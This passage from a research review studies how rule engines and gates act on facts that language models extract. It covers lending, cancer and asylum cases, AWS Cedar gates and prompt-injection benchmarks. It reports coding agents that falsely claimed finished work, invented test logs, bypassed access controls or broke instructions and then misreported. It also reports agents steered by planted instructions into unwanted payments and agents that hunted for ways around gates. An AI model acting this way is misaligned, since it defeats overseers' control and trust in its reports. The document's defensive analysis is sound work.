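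Each argument seems right about a different kind of field. I expect some shading in fields that require an estimate or a judgement, such as weekly hours of care or whether an excuse is reasonable, especially when the claimant is close to the limit. Falsification of a stated figure seems much less likely with the better models, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's record shows that one can't assume the same of every model.

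Researchers could build a direct test from a set of Eastbrook letters without much difficulty. The model would first extract the facts with no purpose given, then extract them again under two rules, one where a low income helps the claimant and one where it hurts. Half the letters would state the income plainly, and the other half would leave the model to infer it from shifts and hourly pay. A third version would hide the rule but keep the field names, to see whether the names alone reveal the outcome.

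The test would need to be large. Suppose 2% of extractions wrongly favour the claimant under a rule where a low income hurts her, and 4% do under a rule where it helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 letters under each rule, or fewer if they used the same letters for both. The customer-service test had 64 cases in which the customer was owed something. That is enough to detect a model that lies half the time, but it could easily miss a two-point difference, which would still mean about 200 extra errors in claimants' favour each year at an office deciding 10,000 claims.

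## Case studies from lending, medicine and software in use

Most of the experiments so far used letters, policies and requests that somebody wrote for a test. An organisation that runs a model on its own files also has to deal with missing documents, papers from an old case mixed in with those for the new one, and some errors that staff correct before anyone counts them. Case studies are the main evidence about these conditions. But few have an answer key, so their error counts mostly cover the errors that somebody noticed, and organisations rarely publish their failures.

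### Loan files with missing documents

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank. Claude Opus 4.8 turned a 90-paragraph lending policy into rules, and Voboril kept the 36 that appeared in at least three of five runs. The model then checked 11 real corporate loan applications against every rule.

In this system, the model reads one rule and the whole application, then gives the verdict itself, without a rule engine. The results therefore can't show how well an engine would do with facts that the model extracted, but they do show what real files are like.

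| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

A policy exception is a departure from policy that the bank may allow but must document. The bank already knew of 13 exceptions in these files, and the model marked 11 of them correctly. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the exception. An engine would have prevented that error, since the model had the right fact and gave the wrong verdict. In the other, the application ended with a list of covenants (conditions that a borrower must keep to) from an earlier loan. The model couldn't determine whether they applied to the new loan, so it didn't flag that the new loan had none, and an engine would not have helped.

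With 13 known exceptions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. The model also found exceptions that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral, and raised some false alarms. Voboril reviewed only selected findings with an expert, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The other 30 exception verdicts are a mix of repeats (several rules can flag the same problem), new discoveries and mistakes. The test also can't provide a false-alarm rate for clean files, because every application in it had a known exception.

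Most of the "missing information" verdicts came from rules that refer to documents the checker couldn't open. One of the "non-compliant" verdicts had a similar cause. The model reported that an application lacked the required industry risk analysis, and Voboril counts this as correct because the analysis wasn't in the material the model received. But that material was incomplete, so the bank may well have had the analysis. A rule engine given `risk_analysis_present=false` would have treated it as a breach, even though the field might have been true only of the documents the model received.

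### Cancer records and a doctor who corrects them

The closest case to the design in the Eastbrook office comes from medicine. In *Expertise Is What We Want*, Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at the company Color Health that works out which tests and scans a cancer patient still needs before treatment. A model translated the clinical guidelines into logical rules, which experts reviewed. In a separate set of requests, a model reads the patient's records and answers a list of questions, such as whether the patient has positive lymph nodes. Each answer is "yes", "no" or "unknown", with an explanation and the sentences that support it. A doctor can correct any answer before the rules select the tests.

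The team ran the system on records from 50 breast cancer and 50 colon cancer patients at the University of California, San Francisco. It processed each patient's records twice, once using those up to diagnosis and once using those up to the start of treatment. A primary care physician employed by Color Health then reviewed the output.

| | Answers about the patient | Tests and scans |
|---|---|---|
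| Total | 12,532 | 2,971 |
| Changed by the physician | 260 (2.1%) | 135 (4.5%) |
| Valid corrections | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Physician's own mistakes | 0.1% | 0.3% |

(The remaining 0.7% of changes to answers came from the way the hospital had removed personal details from the records.)

An error rate of 1.3% means about 160 wrong answers in 200 runs. The true rate is probably higher, because this figure leaves out errors the physician didn't notice. The median review took 2.3 minutes for a colon case, with 36 answers, and 5.2 minutes for a breast case, with about 89, or less than four seconds per answer. That is enough time for a doctor to spot an odd answer, but not to search a medical record for evidence against a plausible one.

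The study doesn't show how many recommendations the wrong answers would have changed, since the physician corrected them before the rules ran. Two of the published examples suggest that only some errors would have changed a recommendation. Under the guidelines, breast cancer patients under 65 qualify for a genetic test. The model answered that one patient was over 65 when she was 56, which could have kept her from getting the test. For another patient, the system's explanation gave her age as 62 instead of 55, which made no difference to the recommendation. Date errors like these accounted for 37% of the valid corrections to answers, and Al-Dajani and colleagues plan to use ordinary code for the arithmetic.

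The reasons the model cites seem to help reviewers. In one case, the model answered that a patient was postmenopausal, and the only reason it gave was that she was over 50. The physician saw this and changed the answer to "unknown".

### What "unknown" does to a decision

As with the missing facts in Eastbrook, the effect of that change depends on the rule that uses the answer. In one example, the system recommended a PET-CT scan because the patient had breast cancer, wasn't pregnant and showed signs of organ involvement. As a rule, that is roughly:

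`scan if breast_cancer and not pregnant and organ_involvement`

Suppose that one of these facts is unknown and the other two support the scan.

| Unknown fact | Engine treats unknown as false | Engine keeps it as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | Recommends the scan | Asks the doctor |
| Organ involvement | Doesn't recommend the scan | Asks the doctor |

Al-Dajani and colleagues don't explain how their engine handles an "unknown". In their design, the doctor sees it first and can fill it in, but a hospital that dropped this review to save time would be relying on the engine's default.

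The physician also removed one scan because the patient's kidney failure and enlarged heart were unrelated to cancer. The team counts this as clinical judgement overriding the guidelines. It could equally count as a wrong fact, because the rule presumably meant organ damage caused by the cancer.

### An official error rate for asylum summaries

Official evaluations of such tools are scarce. One of the few that report an error rate covers the UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which summarises interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the tool uses GPT-4o. A caseworker, rather than a rule engine, decides the claim.

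The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots from 2024. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and withheld 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. That figure doesn't distinguish a wrong date from a missing threat to someone's life. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the faulty summaries broke down by nationality, language or complexity.

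The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found that those made with and without the tool were of similar quality. The specialists had already withheld the bad summaries, so the comparison does not show how a bad summary affects a decision. In the evaluation's survey, six of the 26 users who gave usable responses (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

Unlike the cancer system, the pilot tool gave no references to the source. Its designers left them out to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time because of this. On average, the group with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%.

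The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. When asked in Parliament how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers, the minister Alex Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. He also mentioned quality checks and a feedback process still in preparation, but not specialists who read each summary first (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Alsherif and Deen, who want the government to suspend the tool, report that caseworkers don't have to check its output against the source and that applicants can't see or correct the summaries.

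Norris's rule and that report are compatible, since someone can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. A summary may well help a caseworker read faster by showing what to look for. But a saving of a third is large enough that some caseworkers may no longer be reading every page, and the applicant, who would be the first to notice a mistake, has no chance to do so.

### A commercial gate and the sources of its facts

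Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gate for AI agents that blocks every call unless a rule permits it. Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the gate's full release in March.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount. In simplified form, the rule is:

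`permit if tier == "Platinum" and quantity >= 50, unless product_types includes "limited_edition" or "seasonal_specials"`

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| Identity of the user | Signed identity token |
| Customer tier | Signed identity token |
| Order quantity | The model's call |
| Product types | The model's call |

As AWS points out, the model can't invent or alter the tier. For the other two, AWS says the gate rejects values that aren't permitted, but a false value that fits the rule still passes. If the agent leaves "limited_edition" off the list of product types, the exclusion doesn't apply and the gate permits the discount, as with the overlooked fuel grant. If the tool then discounts an existing order, the customer gets a discount the shop meant to rule out.

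Another of AWS's rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. AWS writes that the gate will always deny such refunds, but the order date is one of the arguments in the tool call. The gate therefore denies a late refund only if the model gives an order date more than 90 days old. Dates were the most common kind of wrong argument in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

A missing date could be worse than a wrong one. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine ignores any policy that produces an error. This is safe for a policy that permits something, because the gate blocks whatever no policy permits, but a policy that forbids something will no longer block it. Cedar can check policies in advance and reject one that uses an optional field without first testing that the field exists. But if the author adds that test by writing "forbid if there is an order date and it is more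 than 90 days ago", the policy still won't block a call without a date. Requiring a recent date in the policy that permits refunds would be safer.

(Rules can go wrong in small ways too. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy it prints allows only amounts below $500.)

Cedar's developers take responsibility for evaluating policies correctly and have proved properties of a formal model of the language. They leave it to users to write the right policies and to keep attackers from modifying the data behind a decision. An agent's developer can't fully protect that data, because it includes arguments supplied by the model, which AWS itself recommends treating as untrusted. These documents are useful for design, but they contain no figures on how often a false argument has passed the gate.

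### When several models translate the same text

AWS has published figures for another product, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's rules. Several language models separately translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver compares the translation with the rules. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* that the translation may contain errors. The product's confidence score is the share of models whose translations have the same meaning. If the score is below a threshold, it reports that the translation is ambiguous and returns up to two competing readings, with scenarios that show how they differ.

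Suppose the Eastbrook schema has an `income` field that doesn't specify gross or net. If two models record £1,570 and one records £1,380, a strict threshold would send both readings to an official. If all three record £1,380, the confidence is perfect and the claim goes through.

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues, a team mostly from AWS, measured the effect of requiring agreement. Their test set had 1,131 valid answers and 558 that were not valid.

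| Method | Valid answers confirmed | Other answers wrongly confirmed | Share of confirmations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| All three agree (default) | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges directly, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

The paper's headline figure is a "soundness" above 99%, meaning that wrong confirmations made up less than 1% of all 1,689 answers. A product that never confirmed anything would score 100% on this measure. For someone relying on a confirmation, the relevant figure is the error rate among confirmations in the last column, which is about one in 18 at the default setting.

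Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong confirmations, but it also removed 148 of the 317 right ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrong answer could do serious harm and a person can review the answers the product doesn't confirm. There would be many to review, because at the default setting the product confirmed only 15% of the valid answers. Not all of these failures are mistranslations, because models also wrote the rules, and a missing rule would have the same effect.

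Agreement can't reveal a fact that the rules have no field for. In AWS's example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no field for whether a note is genuine, the product may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, but this helps only if someone reads the list. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also says that the product doesn't protect against prompt injection and that it reports its findings without blocking anything.

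### Failures that users report in public

Failures of coding assistants are easier to find because users report them on GitHub. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 reports about 13 models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures.

The incidents most relevant to a gate are those in which the agent falsely reported on its own work. Reviewers labeled 86 incidents "deception", meaning the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. They labeled 53 "fabrication", meaning it also produced false evidence, such as an invented test log, and 50 "false assurance", meaning it presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound. The labels describe what the agent wrote, not what it intended. An incident can have more than one label, so the three cover between 86 and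 189 incidents.

In September 2025, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have restored the file when it hadn't. A gate with the rule `deploy if config_restored` would have accepted that claim.

The reviewers also found 100 incidents in which agents got around access controls. Zhang and colleagues' upper limit on wrongful approvals includes a bypass of the gate as one of three ways to fail. We can't estimate the probability of a bypass from these incidents, but they are a reason not to set it at zero.

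None of these counts is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint. Al Hasan and Biswas also warn that public reports favour visible and severe failures and probably underrepresent companies, which can deal with problems internally. The reviewers rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity. They labelled only nine as misuse of a software interface, such as passing arguments in the wrong order, although wrong arguments are common in benchmarks. The study and the benchmarks define these errors differently, but users also have little reason to report a slightly wrong argument that breaks nothing.

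Even an expensive mistake can go unnoticed. One agent set up a database at $375 a month for a small development project, and the developer noticed only when a $2,400 bill arrived six months later. Chethan's account of the bonding station is unusual because it describes a wrong fact that looked like good news. In a benefits office, complaints would also come mostly from people harmed by an error. A claimant who loses the heating allowance because the model overlooked her caring hours has a reason to appeal, while one who gets it because the model recorded her take-home pay will probably never know about the error.

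## Trials of systems that check facts or take them from other sources

An office can act before anyone complains by setting a provenance rule, which requires a field to come from a particular source. In the Eastbrook payment call, for example, the gate could ignore the model's `income_checked=true` and look for the check in the office's own log.

Researchers have tried several alternatives to relying on the facts the model supplies, including databases, users' messages, separate checking programs and second models. Each one stops some wrong facts but lets others through, and most also block some legitimate cases.

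### Looking up the record

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates that read the database. It used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and an agent can change bookings. The agent's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's policy forbids. When GPT-4o mini ran the tasks without a gate, 78% of its failures left the database in a wrong state with no error message.

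Each gate is a short program. Before the agent cancels a booking, one gate looks up the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether any flight has already left, and blocks the cancellation if the policy doesn't allow it. It never uses the agent's account of the booking. With four gates, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the low end of the margin of error on that gain is close to zero.

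The gate doesn't use the model's report, so this design guards against all three origins of a wrong fact, whether the model misread the booking, was steered by an outsider or slanted its report. But the agent still supplies the booking number. If it names the wrong booking and that booking is eligible, the gate will let it cancel another customer's flight, much as the shop's gate allowed the toaster refund.

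Reddy and colleagues also checked the actions blocked by each gate, including a fifth gate that they left out of the final set. They counted a block as false if the benchmark's reference solution includes the blocked action.

| Gate | Blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| Agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage change fits the allowance | 42 | 40 |
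| Basic economy ticket | 18 | 3 |
| Number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 0 |

About one block in five was false, and most of the false blocks came from the baggage gate. All the gates used the same database, so the fault presumably lies in the baggage gate's encoded rule, which taking facts from a reliable record does not fix.

(The team also reports that removing any gate except the cancellation one raised the success rate by 3 to 6 points. That includes the passenger gate, which never made a false block, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.)

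The customer can end up with nothing even when the gate is right to block a call. In one task, the gate kept rejecting the agent's call, the agent kept looking for a way around it, and all five runs failed.

### Accepting what the user says

Many facts aren't in any database. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and from what the user writes, so it ignores an agent's statement that the user approved a payment. A language model turns a written policy into the gate's rules, and a program repairs or rejects faulty ones. One rule, for example, would have blocked every tool until the agent had confirmed the customer's identity, including the two tools that confirm it, so the program exempted those two.

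On the same airline tasks, the share of the agent's changes that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent made a third as many changes because the gate refused 226 attempts, but still completed slightly more tasks than before.

The effect of a false user message depends on what the gate accepts it as evidence for. A user's message is good evidence of what the user wants but poor evidence of what the user is entitled to. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the customer gives a false time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the gates, because the gate took the time from the booking, and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

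The airline's policy also allows a cancellation if the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The booking records the insurance, but the reason may come only from the customer, so a customer who invents an illness will get past any gate that accepts the customer's word. The Eastbrook letter is also a user's message, so a rule that accepts income from it will accept a lie. The office therefore has to choose a source for each field.

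Records can be false as well. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could send someone a small unsolicited payment and then appear in the account's history as a known contact. They didn't test this. An agent that can edit files creates a similar risk. If it writes "income checked" in the case file and the gate later reads the file, the gate treats the model's claim as a record. To prevent this, the office would have to store who wrote each entry and make the gate ignore the agent's entries.

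### The price of trusting only the user

The team then tried the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Under the main rule for the banking tasks, the agent may pay only someone the user has named or paid before. The rules for the other tasks are similar.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With gate | Legitimate tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
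|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

(AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote them, knowing what the attacks were. The losses on banking and travel are small enough to be chance.)

The gate made the agent nearly useless on Slack, a messaging service, because users there ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted. The user's request doesn't include the link, so the gate treats it like a link planted by an attacker. The same problem occurs in one banking task, where the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill. The gate refuses that number whether it is the real one or one that an attacker put there.

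This provenance rule works against steering and against a model that invents its own authority, but how much it interferes with the work depends on the job. It interferes little where users name the people and accounts they mean. A benefits office is closer to the Slack case, because its job is to act on what it finds in letters.

### Can a system verify what the user wanted?

The banking gate didn't stop every unwanted payment. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone the user had paid before, and the gate allowed it. With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. In one of those attacks, the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent four payments of $10,000.

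The rule requires that the user requested the payment, but no record states what a user requested in that sense. The gate uses a substitute:

`requested if payee_named_by_user or payee_in_history`

The substitute for other changes is cruder. A change counts as requested if, for example, the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay". When one user asked the agent to send an email, the gate let through a planted calendar booking because the user had asked for some change. In another run, the user asked the agent to add an event, but the gate blocked it because "add" wasn't on its list of verbs.

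Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a better list would not solve this, because a system can only estimate intent. A program can test whether a payment is under a limit, and someone can confirm it afterwards, but intent has no formal definition and nobody except the user can observe it, even later. User feedback doesn't settle the matter, since it mostly measures what users were willing to tolerate. They recommend that a system report two separate results: a pass or fail on the rules, and an estimate, marked as uncertain, of whether the action matches what the user wanted.

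This objection is fair for any field called `requested_by_user`, but weaker for narrow fields. Whether an account number appears in the user's message is an ordinary fact that a program can check. However, it is only a proxy for what the user wants, and in the diverted payments the two did not match.

A rule engine needs a yes or a no, so somebody must also choose how high the estimate has to be to count as a yes. Bhatia and Neuman warn that a low threshold lets through unwanted actions, while a high one produces so many requests for confirmation that people approve them without reading. They would set the threshold according to how hard the action is to undo. Unread approvals could be a problem for *NOMOS*, where missing confirmations accounted for 61% of the blocks on the airline tasks and 84% on a set of retail tasks. A language model played the customers in those tests, so the results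 don't show whether real people would keep reading what they were approving.

In the paper's main example, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's software then requires the tenant's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the tenant loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth sharing the data for. The paper proposes attaching a recovery step to the permission itself, but it is a position paper and reports no trial of the idea.

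### Certificates from separate checkers

Zhang and colleagues presented the bound on wrongful approvals with a design called the evidence-carrying agent, in which only separate checkers, not the model, can certify facts. For example, the model might propose emailing a report to an address on a web page.

1. The model proposes the action and gives its reasons.
2. A fixed list for that type of action sets out what has to be true. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the text must match the user's intent and the policy must allow the attachment.
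3. Separate programs examine the page itself. One parses its code, one reads the text in the screenshot and one reads the description that the page provides for screen readers. Each issues certificates recording what it found, where, with what confidence and whether the source is trusted.
4. The gate compares the certificates with the list. It allows the action if they cover everything. If something is missing and the action is reversible, it asks the user. It blocks the action if a certificate contradicts it or if a required source is missing.
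5. The system logs the decision and the evidence.

A certificate can show only that certain words are on the screen. One example states, with confidence 0.93, that "Pay Vendor A" appears in a certain region, and marks the words as untrusted so that the gate doesn't treat them as permission. A source counts as trustworthy only if at least one checker marks it as trusted and none marks it as untrusted.

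The paper's results are all zeros, but they don't all mean the same thing.

| Test | Certificates | Unsafe actions allowed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded tasks | Assumed correct | 0 of 4,805 | 0.08% |
| Forged evidence, after fixes | Produced by the checkers | 0 of 1,700 | 0.2% |
| Complete tasks | Produced by the checkers | 0 of 140 | 2.7% |
| Live browser tasks | Produced by the checkers | 0 of 85 | 4.3% |

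In the replay, the researchers supplied correct certificates. A gate that blocks every action without the right certificate was therefore certain to score zero, so the test shows only that the code works as intended. In the self-certification comparison, which used the same replay, the model issued its own certificates and the gate allowed all 4,805 unsafe actions and all 2,683 safe ones. This shows that such a gate adds nothing when the model certifies every action it proposes, but it doesn't measure how often a model would certify something false if asked to check carefully.

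The other three tests do measure the checkers. Before the team added four fixes, 15% of 1,500 forgeries got past the gate. Afterwards, none of 1,700 did. However, in four of the 17 types of attack, one checker still accepted every forgery, and the gate blocked them only because the other checkers rejected them. Removing a single fix let one type of attack through every time.

The upper bounds need some care. When a test finds no failures in `n` attempts, the formula is:

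`upper bound = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)`

The 0.2% bound assumes that each attempt is an independent sample of the attacks the gate will face. The 1,700 forgeries were 100 versions each of 17 attacks, and a checker usually accepted either all 100 or none. If each of the 17 attacks counts as one attempt, the bound rises to about 18%, and this still assumes that the next attacker will use a similar attack. In another test, attackers who could remove or rename the data fields that a parser relied on succeeded in 428 of 600 attempts, though they would need access to the system's own infrastructure.

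The bound for the complete tasks is based on the 140 unsafe tasks out of 200. The other 60 were legitimate, and the agent finished all of them. When the gate used only one checker, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through.

The system interfered little with legitimate actions. The live browser version sent 5 of 35 to the user for confirmation, all because it couldn't verify the website's domain. In a separate replay with certificates taken from parsed data, 117 decisions changed from "allow" to "block" and none changed the other way.

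Writing the lists may be a bigger problem. A missing decisive predicate was one of the three ways a wrongful approval could occur in the earlier bound. When GPT-5.4 wrote lists for 12 new tools, it included 46% of the 50 conditions that experts considered necessary, or 88% on a looser count. Attack tests and an expert's review brought the total to 100%, though a list that an expert has approved will naturally match what experts think belongs on it.

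This design deals with misreading, steering and a dishonest model, as long as the checkers work and the fact is in the document. It can't certify that an email's wording matches what the user meant. A checker could certify that the Eastbrook letter contains "£1,380 a month", but it would take a payroll record to show what the claimant earns.

### Labels attached on arrival

A rule engine may need to know only what kind of data it is handling. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) study agents that pass work to other agents. For example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent hands the formatting to a helper agent. The contract contains a planted instruction for the helper to send the terms to an outside address.

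In this design, a connector (software that links an agent to a source such as an email system) fetches the contract and labels it confidential. A separate grant lists which labels the helper may handle, what it may do with data that carries them and where it may send that data. The gate checks each action against the grant, and a helper can never pass on more authority than it has.

The team ran 45 attacks and 45 legitimate tasks while introducing mistakes into the labels and grants.

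| Mistake | Attacks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Grant includes an outside address | 30 | 0 |
| Outside address and missing labels | 30 | 0 |
| Missing labels only | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label that the grant doesn't cover | 0 | 45 |
| Permission to send is missing | 0 | 45 |
| Purpose is too broad | 0 | 45 |

Four other variations, such as extra labels, had no effect.

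The zero in the top row again follows from the gate's definition, so the mistakes are more informative. Those that fail closed stop all work, so somebody will notice and fix them within hours. Mistakenly including an outside address in the grant lets through two thirds of the attacks while every legitimate task still runs normally, so nobody has a reason to look. Tran-Truong and colleagues suggest that a person or a company rule should confirm any new outside destination before it enters a grant.

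The prototype doesn't fully prevent agents from controlling the labels. Under the design, an agent can't remove a label, but in one set of tests the gate relied on labels that the agent itself declared, so a compromised agent could leave them out. The engine would then be deciding on a fact that the model supplied, which is the original problem.

Some leaks also went through permitted channels. In a trial where agents running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, talked to each other over several turns, the gate cut leaks from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked tasks and blocked no legitimate tasks. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent has to post comments that outsiders can read, and the gate checks where data goes but not what the comments contain.

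Labels mainly defend against steering, and they would equally restrain a model with its own reasons to send data elsewhere. They don't help with misreading. If Eastbrook labelled each document by its source, an agent couldn't pass off a claimant's letter as a payroll record, but it could still copy the wrong number from the payroll record.

### A second reader

Another option is to keep the extracted fact but have a second system read the same text. The result depends on what happens when the two readings differ.

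Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, tested a system in which hand-written extraction rules read the text first and a language model, gpt-oss-120b, reads it second. The test used 400 synthetic maintenance orders modelled on those of a rice mill, with shorthand such as "brg" for a bearing. The rules identified the type of failure correctly in 88.9% of cases and the model in 55.4%. Many actual repairs in the data are labelled "Preventive", and the model often took the label literally and recorded them as planned work.

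When Raj let the model overrule the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the records, in a dataset with 357 real ones. Imagine a rule engine with this rule:

`inspect if failures_in_60_days >= 3`

It would have missed machines that kept breaking down, and nothing in its log would have looked wrong. The system's accuracy at finding the cause of repeated failures also fell, from 23 of 28 questions (82.1%) to 21 (75.0%), but a difference of two questions is much weaker evidence of harm than the lost failures.

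Raj then changed the policy so that when the rules and the model disagree, the system keeps the rules' answer, lowers its confidence score and moves the case up a technician's review queue. The model may also fill certain fields that the rules left empty. It filled 13 correctly and 4 incorrectly, which raised accuracy on the repair performed from 93.0% to 95.0% and on symptoms from 59.7% to 61.1%. An error rate of 4 in 17 is tolerable for suggestions that a technician will see, but would be poor for a field that decides a payment.

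The rules had an advantage because Raj wrote their vocabulary alongside the program that generated the test data. On real notes, the model might well be more accurate. The case for sending disagreements to a person holds either way, because once one value overwrites the other, nobody can see that they differed. This policy blocks no cases outright, but it takes technicians' time, and Raj hasn't measured how much or whether they would do the reviews.

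A second model can also approve or reject actions directly. Zhang and colleagues tried five versions of a GPT-5.4 judge, which approved between 79% and 99% of unsafe actions. The version that approved the fewest completed only 71% of the legitimate tasks. These rates may not be typical, because GPT-5.4 with a different prompt blocked all 40 unsafe actions in another set. But when the user's own instruction named a plausible but untrusted website, such as a fake billing page, that judge allowed four of six payments on the grounds that the user had asked for them. The gate blocked all six because the sites weren't on its list.

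On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in success between their gate and a strong model that read the whole conversation before each change. The strong model made runs 74% longer on average. When a weaker model did the checking, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, half the rate with the gate.

A second reader is useful mainly against misreading, and only where the two readers make different mistakes.

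### Matching a value to its source

The simplest check is to confirm that the extracted text appears in the document. Bendová and colleagues used a program to restore the exact wording of Slovak verdicts. It looked for the passage most similar to the model's output and, if nothing was similar enough, treated the output as invented.

Their figures show why replacing each output with the original passage is better than only testing how similar the two are. Of 100 outputs, only 26 matched the verdict exactly, while 71 were 95–99% similar and three were 80–94% similar. The average output had 1,257 characters. At that length, an output with one wrong digit would still be more than 99.9% similar and would pass almost any threshold, whereas replacing it with the original passage would correct the digit.

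This works less well for the short values that a rule engine needs. A salary has no surrounding words to align, so the program has to look for the number itself. If it requires an exact match, it will reject a correct "1380" when the letter has "£1,380". If it allows looser matches, it may accept the wrong number. The program also has nothing to match when the model returns no output, as happened with five of the 400 verdicts in the Slovak test. Those verdicts were too long or set off the model's safety filter, probably by mentioning drugs. An office would need a person to handle such cases.

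Source matching guards against one kind of misreading, the invented value. It shows that the words appear in the source, but not that they are true or that they have the meaning the field requires. Take-home pay entered in the wrong field, a permission planted in the source, and a one-sided selection of quotations would therefore all pass.

*NOMOS* gives an example of how checking only that a value appears in a request can allow the wrong action. Its gate lets an agent delete a file if the file's number appears in the user's request. In one run, the user asked the agent to delete file 11 and the gate refused. The agent then deleted file 1, and the gate allowed it because the request contained a numbered list.
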